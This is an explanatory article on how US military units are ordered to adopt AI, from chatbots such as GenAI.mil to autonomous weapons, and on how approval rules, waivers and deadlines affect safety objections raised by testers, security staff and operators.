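# Military adoption of AI under orders from above, and what happens to safety objections

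## Who decides that a military unit will use a new AI system?

Military adoption of artificial intelligence covers how armed forces buy, approve and routinely use AI software, in offices and headquarters as well as in weapons. In the United States, senior officials have ordered units of every kind to adopt it. The broadest order is an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026. (The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so both names appear on its documents.) People who use, test, secure or supply these systems have raised safety objections, which are stated concerns that a system may harm its users, other troops, civilians or the mission, including through weak security or unreliable output.

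What happens to a safety objection depends a good deal on who has to approve the system. Officials in different offices must each sign for a new system, and each is responsible for one question about it.

### Chatbots, decision support and autonomous weapons

A general chatbot answers questions and drafts text on almost any subject. The Pentagon's main example is GenAI.mil, a platform with commercial AI models that serves a workforce of three million, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A wrong answer does harm only when someone acts on it, such as a mechanic who tightens a helicopter bolt to a torque setting the chatbot invented. Most errors will be small, but there are a great many users, and some will paste in information that should never have left the unit.

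A decision-support system sorts information and proposes actions, while a person formally decides. One example is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built and US commands use for intelligence and targeting. If such a system mistakes a clinic for a barracks, the clinic may appear on a list of proposed targets, and the officer who approves the list may be the last check. That check is more reliable when the officer has time and a second source of information, and less reliable under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

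The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It treats semi-autonomous weapons separately because they engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Phalanx gun on US warships, which in automatic mode finds and fires at incoming missiles, is an old example of an autonomous weapon. If such a weapon misidentifies a target, it fires unless somebody intervenes within seconds, and every copy of the software has the same fault.

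How a unit uses AI matters as much as the software itself. A staff officer who asks a chatbot to rank possible targets has turned it into a decision-support system, perhaps without telling anyone. The line between decision support and autonomy is also moving. In June 2026 the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but the same report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described a revised targeting doctrine that envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees a more basic problem in the lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

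### From a stated need to a system in use

Suppose an Army base wants to protect itself from small drones with cameras, radars, a gun, and software that can tell a hostile drone from a bird.

The first step is a requirement, a statement of what the unit needs. For decades, a service wrote a lengthy justification and sent it through layers of approval at the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff under the most senior US officer (Inside Government Contracts, *JCIDS Rewired*, 2025). The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) began to dismantle that process. The Army now approves its own requirement, and the Joint Staff validates only what the law requires, within 15 days and after one round of comments. Other services and commands, which used to raise objections during Joint Staff reviews, have lost most of their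 opportunity to do so.

Government agencies sometimes acquire AI without a requirement for it. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes a civilian agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot with it because the vendor offered one.

A contracting officer signs the contract on behalf of a program manager. Under the reforms of November 2025, a portfolio acquisition executive ranks above the manager and, according to The Washington Times (2025), oversees many systems and can shift resources between them. Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) describes the same reforms as putting the whole buying system on a "wartime footing". Rival bidders can protest an award. The program's own engineers and lawyers can press for terms on testing and data, and should do so before the contract is signed, because GAO has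 warned that a buyer who leaves out AI terms runs a higher risk of unplanned costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

The software needs an authority to operate, or ATO, before it may run on a military network. Security staff examine the system and list its weaknesses. An authorizing official, who answers for the risk to the network, then approves it, approves it with conditions, or refuses. The security staff can object, but the official decides. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer. In the Army, approval for the office network does not carry over to devices in the field, so the drone defense might need more than one approval. Similar checks now apply to the tools that programmers use. An instruction that took effect in September 2026, summarized in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software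 Development*, requires a person to approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function.

Testing comes in two forms. In developmental testing, engineers check the system against its specification while they can still change the design. In operational testing, typical users work with it in realistic conditions to find out whether it works and is safe in service. A camera that recognizes drones well on a test range may do much worse at dusk, when the guards watching the screen are tired and the attacker has painted his drones. Courtney adds that the Pentagon's test manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, since a model can do very well on examples it was trained on.

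The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for the largest programs and for others the Pentagon places under the office's oversight. Testers sign a report on what they found, but someone else signs the decision to field the system. Testing and fielding may become less separate for autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a single task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers inside the organization that deploys a system would seem to be in a weaker position to object, though the arrangement is too new to have a record.

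Because the gun is a weapon, it must also go through a weapons review, which a chatbot does not. In that review, lawyers check the purchase against domestic and international law, in particular the law of war.

If the gun can fire by itself, the Department of Defense directive adds a senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Any one of them can block the weapon by withholding approval. But the base's gun would probably be exempt from this review. The directive exempts weapons that defend an occupied installation against sudden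 or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they engage only objects such as drones, not people.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. People often assume it does one or the other. The policy may change soon, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

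Testing cannot remove every fault, so someone has to decide which ones to accept. Risk acceptance is a signed decision by a named official to field a system despite a known hazard. Under the military's safety standard, more serious hazards go to higher-ranking officials. Safety engineers describe the hazard and can recommend against fielding. Even for autonomous weapons, the directive's goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission goes ahead, and a tester and a commander may disagree in good faith about what level is acceptable.

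Fielding means placing a system in operational use. This includes prototypes that troops use in operations, but not systems in tests, exercises or experiments. A unit can therefore use an autonomous weapon for some time as an "experiment" before the checks on fielding apply. The Army must also certify that operators have trained on the system and understand its limits, and the regional commander may use it only in ways that match its testing and approval. Commanders may soon be able to choose their own mix of autonomous systems under Project Agincourt, a September 2026 plan described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

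The operator, the service member who uses the system, comes last. Operators have a formal voice in operational testing if the testers pick their unit, and afterwards they can report faults to their commander. None of these approvals requires an operator's signature. For a unit getting a chatbot, the process is even shorter, because central offices buy and approve GenAI.mil and the unit gets a login.

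### Faster routes

Congress and the Pentagon have created several ways around the slowest parts of this path, and they do not all shorten the same part.

Other transaction agreements are deals for research, prototypes and follow-on production that mostly fall outside the federal purchasing regulation. They shorten the contract step. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Because the regulation mostly does not apply, these agreements do not automatically include standard protective clauses. Officials have to think of the clauses and write them in, as GAO noted.

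The military uses simplified procedures to buy products already on sale to the public. It spends less time soliciting offers and generally needs no certified cost data from the seller. It also skips most of the design work, so it had no influence over how the company built or trained the model.

Under the software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon introduced in 2020, a brief statement of needs replaces the long requirements document, and the program aims to deliver usable software within a year. Testers evaluate successive versions instead of a single finished product. This suits software that changes every month, but it means testers have to keep up with those changes.

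A system bought through any of these routes still needs an ATO, and a weapon must still be tested under the directive. Hegseth is trying to speed up these approvals. His counter-drone memo of September 28, 2026 would apply to the base's gun. The Pentagon's release, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a goal of cutting ATO times for tested systems from months to days or weeks. Services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need.

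The memo also requires whoever rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an authority has not answered in 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Much of this is sensible, since repeating an identical review finds little and a written reason is better than a silent delay. But a reviewer who has doubts and no proof yet will notice that rejecting a request, unlike approving it, brings attention from above. The exact terms may have changed, since Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that Hegseth had reissued what appears to be the same memo.

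### Rules the Pentagon can waive, and orders a soldier can refuse

Some of the steps rest on statutes, which bind the Pentagon until Congress changes them. Others rest on directives, instructions and manuals that the Pentagon wrote and can waive or rewrite itself. For example, the Department of War memo could abolish the old requirements process, but the Joint Staff had to keep the functions that section 181 of Title 10, the body of law on the armed forces, assigns to it. Similarly, the Barrier Removal Board that the Department of War (2026) announced in its AI strategy can waive only "non-statutory requirements".

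Many safety checks rest partly on statute and partly on departmental policy, and an objector has a stronger case when a statute requires the check. Federal law obliges agencies to secure their information systems, but the Pentagon largely sets the detailed ATO procedure itself. Congress requires operational testing before the largest weapons programs go into full production, but departmental policy alone may govern testing for a small AI purchase. The senior review of autonomous weapons is also departmental policy, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Congress has been adding statutory duties specific to AI. According to Courtney, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires, among other things, a cybersecurity policy for AI and a team to assess AI models.

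US military law makes it an offense for a system's operator, like any other service member, to disobey a lawful order, and it presumes that orders are lawful. A service member who refuses an order does so at personal risk, and a court may decide later who was right. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime, which the service member must refuse.

An order to write reports with a chatbot that makes things up is lawful, even if it seems foolish to the sergeant who receives it. An order to keep using targeting software that the operator thinks is unreliable is ordinarily lawful too. An order to fire on people the operator knows are civilians is unlawful, regardless of what the software recommends. Other cases are harder to judge. If a commander tells a targeting team to approve every proposal without checking, the team has a serious legal complaint,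 because the law of war requires feasible precautions to verify targets. But a junior operator may not know what checks were done elsewhere, and would risk their career by refusing on a guess. Most safety concerns involve lawful orders, which the operator can object to but then has to obey.

### Four kinds of objection

Objections to the drone defense at the base could take four forms. A technical safety objection is that the system fails in a way that hurts someone, for instance because the camera misidentifies a friendly drone as hostile. A security objection is that an enemy could tamper with the model, feed it false data or steal information through it. A legal objection is that buying or using the system would break the law. An ethical objection is that a machine should not make this decision, even if the system works and the law allows it.

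Testers and safety engineers handle technical and safety objections, the authorizing official handles security objections, and lawyers handle legal ones. Ethical objections have the least defined route. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and senior officials check autonomous weapons against them during review, but an operator with a moral doubt about a system already in use has no formal process comparable to the authorization to operate (ATO) for raising it. One fault can raise several kinds of objection. For example, a camera that misidentifies drones may also misidentify people.

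What follows is mainly about technical safety and security objections. These are the objections that a test, a log or a simulated attack can often confirm or refute, so readers can judge whether the objector was right as well as whether anyone listened.

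## What have US forces been ordered to adopt, and how are the orders enforced?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, US forces received orders to adopt small drones, a general chatbot, AI in planning and exercises, and then a command for autonomous warfare. Hegseth or officials who report to him issued most of these orders, and President Donald Trump issued one. Most of the orders have deadlines, but deadlines have little effect if nobody checks them. The January 2026 strategy memo goes further than the others because it gives senior officials monthly reports, rankings and a say over money, so they can see who is adopting slowly and act on it.

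### Drones for every squad

The first order is the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), which Hegseth signed on July 10, 2025 to carry out a presidential order from the previous month. He wanted every squad, a group of about nine soldiers, to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with priority for combat units in the Indo-Pacific. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the deadline as the end of fiscal 2026 (September 30) and interpreted it as applying to Army squads. The department also issued a version marked "Corrected Copy", so the date may differ between versions.

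A soldier can fly many of these drones by hand, with little AI on board. But Hegseth also asked for drones that log data every day so that engineers can retrain the models overnight, and for software updates within hours of an automated security check.

The biggest change was to let a colonel, or anyone of equal grade, grant a small drone its authority to operate, as well as buy it, test it and train with it. The person who wants the drone can therefore also be the one responsible for its security. The colonel cannot delegate this power, and the drone must comply with statute and stay on a closed network that is not connected to the Pentagon's.

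Hegseth also dropped the airworthiness requirements for drones of up to 55 pounds, with few exceptions, and had those requirements removed from the joint training standards. He reasoned that small drones resemble munitions more than airplanes. That makes sense for a two-pound quadcopter over an empty range, but less sense for a fifty-pound drone over a barracks, which the order also covers.

The directive also affects people's careers. Superiors are to rate contracting officers and program executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness. The criteria don't include safety. Base commanders are accountable for how well they integrate drones into their bases, and boards that review requests to arm a small drone have 30 days to respond. Hegseth also asked for a searchable list of approved drones that would include supply-chain findings, test evaluations and user ratings. If troops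 can add ratings, later buyers would at least see complaints about bad drones.

The Pentagon followed up by asking industry for more than 300,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. Nearly a year after the directive, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth conceded that the United States had "been slow to field these capabilities at scale". This suggests that easier approvals had not been enough, although he was writing about several years, so it does not prove that his own order had failed.

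### A chatbot for the whole workforce

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with a government version of Google's chatbot Gemini. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the platform was cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and everyone could take free training. The department also claimed, without giving figures, that grounding answers in Google Search makes them reliable and greatly reduces hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up.

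On the same day, Hegseth told service members, civilian employees and contractors to start using the platform immediately. He said he wanted AI "in your battle rhythm every single day", meaning in a unit's regular routine (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). On its own, an instruction like this is hard to enforce on three million people, and a Pentagon poster that month only encouraged staff to use the tool.

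The services reinforced the instruction by making GenAI.mil the standard tool and sometimes removing the alternatives. By early February 2026, every military branch except the Coast Guard had adopted it, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy called it the "mandated platform". The Air Force was retiring its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, while the Army let people keep some older tools. Users were already raising security and safety concerns about the rollout.

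In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also moved its search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). A staff officer who only wants to use the search engine to look up a regulation now has to log in to the platform, and presumably counts as a user.

### How the January 2026 memo puts pressure on people

Hegseth issued the AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026. It was one of three coordinated memos that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and a speech at SpaceX followed on January 12. The strategy memo committed the Department of War to becoming an "AI-first" force. In it, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The pressure on commanders comes from reports, rankings, funding decisions and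 the need to explain a refusal. Hegseth named no punishment for a commander who adopts AI slowly.

The memo names seven Pace-Setting Projects, which are supposed to show everyone else how fast to move. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new tactics, Agent Network develops AI for battle management and for decisions up to and including strikes, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years, and Project Grant deals with deterrence. The last two are GenAI.mil itself and Enterprise Agents, for software agents that do office work.

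Each project has one accountable leader, who must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and to the under secretary for research and engineering. These meetings are a good place to raise a serious fault, and a better one than most program managers ever get. But the memo makes deployment speed and cycle time the focus of the monthly reports, so a month spent on repairs would look like slow progress. The first demonstrations with real users were due within six months, by July 9, 2026. Hegseth did not require the Pentagon to publish the results of the demonstrations or the monthly reports, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what a project achieved by its deadline.

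Every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own. The requirement covers both the agency that runs grocery stores on bases and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. It applies whether or not an organization has three problems that AI would solve. The CDAO ranks the projects by speed and impact and reports on them monthly, so a sensible manager would probably choose something easy to finish. That may be harmless for a grocery store, but a combatant command might choose a quick project where errors could do serious harm.

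Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A program manager who has just finished testing one model may have to start again a month later. Courtney estimated that a security approval alone usually takes three to six months. The Pentagon can save time by approving a platform once and then swapping models inside it, or by having one office accept another's approval. But approving the platform does not guarantee that a new model will give the right torque setting for a helicopter bolt, even if the old model did.

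In practice, new suppliers took much longer than a month. Hegseth promised in his January speech that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil "later this month". In February, MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described Grok as already on the platform and reported a new partnership with OpenAI. Yet *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the rollout of both at the start of September as the platform's expansion beyond Gemini. Some users may have had Grok earlier. The delay is not clearly a breach of the 30-day rule, because the rule is about new models, and connecting a new company takes more work than updating an old model.

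Under the memo, the CDAO must measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps the mission, and future funding is to depend mainly on these measures. Counting logins is much easier than measuring mission impact. If logins end up counting for more, managers will have a reason to push people to use tools they distrust, and withdrawing a faulty tool will reduce its recorded use. If mission impact is measured well, the same rule could get bad tools cancelled.

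Commanders also have to include AI in their exercises. The Pentagon's office for cost assessment reviews the funding of any exercise or experiment that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. The memo orders a review, not an automatic cut. It does not define "meaningfully", so a commander might add a chatbot to an exercise in evacuating wounded soldiers just to avoid a review. There is still a good case for the rule if somebody records the failures, because it is much better to discover that a system fails in an exercise than in a war.

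Officials who guard data face a different deadline. They can approve a request from the CDAO without justification, but they must justify a denial within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. The rule helps when an office refuses out of habit, and Hegseth complained in his speech that too much useful data was locked away. But a security officer may suspect that several harmless files become sensitive when combined, and a week is not much time to prove it.

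The Barrier Removal Board is the strongest of these mechanisms. It meets monthly under the same under secretary, can waive requirements not set by statute, and can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Hegseth listed security approvals and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate. In the speech, he called the board a SWAT team and said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. Lopez's Pentagon account of the speech, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, describes the aim as "eliminating naysayers".

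Suppose a tester wants six more weeks to find out whether a targeting tool works in smoke. The program manager can now ask the board to waive the test, unless the test is required by law. Hegseth did not specify in the memo who sits on the board or whether it must hear from the tester before deciding. Even if the board rarely grants waivers, a tester who knows about it may ask for less time.

The Pentagon is also trying to speed up approvals without waiving them. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it was piloting AI agents to automate parts of the authority to operate process. Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type out long documents. This would help if it gives security staff more time to attack the system and look for holes.

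Under the memo, each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint an AI integration lead, and a senior official on the Joint Staff reports to Hegseth every quarter on the services' progress. The memo also required contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, receives progress reports, hears refusals to share data and runs the board that grants waivers. His job is also to speed up the lead projects, so an objector who thinks one is moving too fast would have to persuade him.

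### How many people use GenAI.mil?

The best-known figures come from Michael. In June 2026 he said that there had been 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million people were now "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported this as growth in GenAI.mil's daily users.

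The 1.5 million figure is almost certainly a count of everyone who had ever used the platform. In early February, officials had reported 1.1 million "unique users" to date, and DefenseScoop (2026) gave 1.2 million "discrete users" in April. On June 23, eleven days after Michael's remarks were published, the CDAO said over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil. If 1.5 million of them had been daily users, more than nine in ten people who ever tried the platform were using it every day. That is hard to believe of any office software, especially when many people must have opened it once because the secretary told them to.

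The number of prompts also suggests light use. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since the launch, or about 44 prompts per user in over five months. If the 1.1 million users in early February had each typed one prompt per working day from then on, they would have produced more than 70 million.

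The 80,000 figure is doubtful as a starting point. Michael said the number was low because people did not know where to go for AI or what the rules were, and that his office then launched Gemini. He seems to have meant people who used any AI tool before GenAI.mil existed. Gemini was on the platform from the first day, so The Next Web cannot be right that the platform launched to little interest and Gemini rescued it later.

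Around 1.5 million people, out of a workforce of 3 to 3.5 million, probably used GenAI.mil at least once in its first six months, which is still very fast adoption. Over a million of them started in the first two months, soon after Hegseth's instruction. Michael attributes this to people who already knew chatbots from home and only needed access at work. The instruction and this familiarity probably both helped.

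The number of GenAI.mil users kept rising. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave the total for early July. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the first figure for a specific period. If that figure counts individual people rather than visits, well over half the workforce used the platform that week. ChatGPT and Grok had just been rolled out, so curiosity may explain some of the use.

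These numbers don't measure the quality of the answers, and The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had published no error rates or quality assessments. It is also unclear how much people use the custom agents they build, which are small programs that carry out a task in several steps. The CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents in June, while Edwards reported more than 100,000 in July, but these totals include any agent that was built, even if no one used it again.

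### Office work is not combat

Michael said that his figures concerned "the average employee" and not "the warfighters in Central Command". His examples were job descriptions and reports to Congress, where he claimed that AI could cut 200 hours of work to five. At that time 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every thirty users, and there was a waiting list. That ratio is tolerable for drafting job descriptions that somebody reads afterwards, but it would be alarming for choosing targets.

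Combat units mostly get AI through other systems, such as Maven Smart System and the software in drones and their defenses. Michael said that every combatant command now has access to AI, but that doesn't show how much a command relies on it to plan strikes. He also said that people still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to hit a target, based on factors such as the weather and the position of allied forces. An error in timing can also kill people. For example, if the software has the wrong position for a friendly patrol, a strike on a valid target could hit the patrol.

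We therefore can't infer much about AI in combat from GenAI.mil's usage figures, or about chatbots from the drone directive's deadline for squads. The separation between chatbots and combat AI may not last, because the January memo calls for GenAI.mil at all classification levels, and at the end of June Stanley said that the Pentagon was looking at extending it to higher ones. War plans and target lists are classified, so planners can ask the chatbot about them once it is on those networks.

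### The president's memorandum of June 2026

Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dates from June 5 and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It replaces the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security, and its policy has four parts: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. The part on adoption repeats much of what Hegseth had ordered. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers, make the most advanced models available "without delay", and revise their buying procedures within 120 days so that their staff no longer lag behind the public.

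The memorandum's section on assurance gives objectors a presidential order to cite. Trump requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. By October 3 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to send the White House standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Trump also asks for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A program manager who hears from Hegseth's office that testing is a blocker can reply that the president has ordered it. The Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's own rules but presumably not an instruction from the president, so a test justified by this memorandum might be harder to remove.

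The memorandum is less specific than the January memo, which sets out what a project leader must report every month. It does not state how much testing is enough. Commanders remain "responsible and accountable" for lawful use and for privacy at every level, even when other people chose and rushed the systems. As is usual for such documents, the memorandum gives nobody the right to enforce it in court.

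The directive on autonomous weapons had to be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and Hegseth must review it every year after that. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

### Toward an Autonomous Warfare Command

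On June 29, 2026, Hegseth further centralized the orders on drones by creating a single manager for unmanned systems. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and has authority over small and medium drones, robotic boats and ground vehicles, swarming software and counter-drone weapons, though most of the largest existing programs are exempt. The manager can redirect money, decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees operational testing and sets safety certification standards. The manager can halt the fielding of any system, to the extent the law allows.

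An official who is convinced that a drone is dangerous can now stop it without waiting for several offices to agree, which a safety engineer may well like. But the same official is in charge of getting drones to the troops, under a memo that declares "speed of execution is paramount". Bad test results can reach the deputy secretary, whose quarterly updates must include the results of operational tests. Congress may have more difficulty learning of them, because heads of Pentagon organizations have to coordinate with the manager before they discuss unmanned systems, including testing, with Congress.

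On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in use, and a one-year effort called Project Agincourt to prepare it. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes a method Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which operators, engineers and companies develop weapons together and frontline units get more control over the money. The military will test the systems in realistic exercises, and in combat when possible, to decide which ones to expand.

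Operators could gain a lot from this, because they come last in the ordinary process and here they would work beside the engineer who can fix the fault. But a test in combat also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. Such a test counts as fielding, so an autonomous weapon should still go through the senior review first, unless it has an exemption or a waiver.

The project's leaders are Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In an open letter in October, they promised to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a fielded solution, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*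 also quotes their promise that the Pentagon will expand or cut systems based on evidence from competitions, exercises and combat. How well this works depends on whether the evidence includes near misses and strikes on the wrong target, or mainly successes.

Orders at this level quickly become deadlines for program managers. On October 1, one day after the speech, the acting Army secretary issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and other systems by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review. Funding is growing too. The Next Web puts the 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at $54.6 billion, compared with $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy the year before.

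West and Strasiser set the next deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command in a one-page memo dated November 30. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the services were to receive directions on robotics careers by December 4, talks with Congress about the command's powers were due by December 31, and the nomination of a commander should reach Trump by January 7, 2027. The command is supposed to begin work by October 1, 2027. New career fields would give the services specialists who know the machines well enough to notice when something is wrong, but those specialists' promotions would also depend on the success of autonomous weapons.

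Sources disagree about how far Congress can slow this down. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorization by statute. National Law Review argues that the president can establish one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the special buying powers may need legislation and the commander needs Senate confirmation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational testing and more limited buying powers. West and Strasiser write that if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities. So a delay in Congress might leave the new command weaker without stopping work on it.

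Hegseth has also given suppliers a role in planning for future warfare. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he chose Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, to lead a study of the subject with former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell to the Pentagon. The group's report on capabilities the military lacks is due in January 2027.

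### A new name for the office in charge

The CDAO, which has to track, rank and report on much of this, became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) in November 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that the new term changes no regulation and marks no technical advance. Stanley still runs the office and said its programs would continue uninterrupted.

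The redesign of the office's website matters more than the name, because the site used to describe the office's structure and now lists two people, Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System program, and an anonymous source told Vincent that the previous director had left and that several other senior positions were empty. Under the January memo, each lead project was to have a "single accountable leader." An analyst who finds that Maven has mislabeled a building can still tell her commander, but the commander can no longer find out from the public website whom to warn in the program.

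## When does speed justify fielding a system before it is fully tested?

Hegseth's orders rest on his claim in the Department of War strategy memo of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He gave no evidence for it there, but slow purchasing can kill people. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for mine-resistant vehicles they had urgently requested. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the delays led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines. Anyone who wants another six months of tests has to consider cases like this.

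### The case for speed

The usual argument for speed is rivalry. Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, adds that a war with China might leave no time to catch up. The military would need years to develop new training, supply chains and tactics as well as new machines.

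Some delays also make nobody safer. Replicator, a program that began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap drones within two years but had delivered only hundreds by then. The program included the Switchblade, a small drone that carries a warhead into its target. One office managed it as an aircraft and another managed it as a munition.

Security approvals are another example. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that getting a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, much longer than the usual wait Courtney gives. They also cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported waiting less than six months. Offices that are supposed to accept each other's approvals often redo the whole review. Reviewers examine one fixed version of the software, so by the time they approve an AI model, its users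 may want a newer one.

Finally, real use reveals faults that test ranges miss. The Switchblade's early tests did not prepare it for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, and it performed poorly there. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* makes the economic argument that if regulators can learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption lets them find and correct the harms sooner, especially if they can reverse the adoption. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That policy is reasonable for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but less reassuring for targeting software, because nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building.

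### How much of the delay comes from testing?

Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The Barrier Removal Board can waive a test, but other barriers would remain, such as a shortage of batteries that American factories don't make.

When a system is held up in testing, the system itself may be the problem. The Navy signed a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided to get rid of it in 2024. These later problems suggest that the six years between first flight and clearance were not simply wasted. The missile defense system THAAD failed tests for years in the 1990s, and its manufacturer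 told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame.

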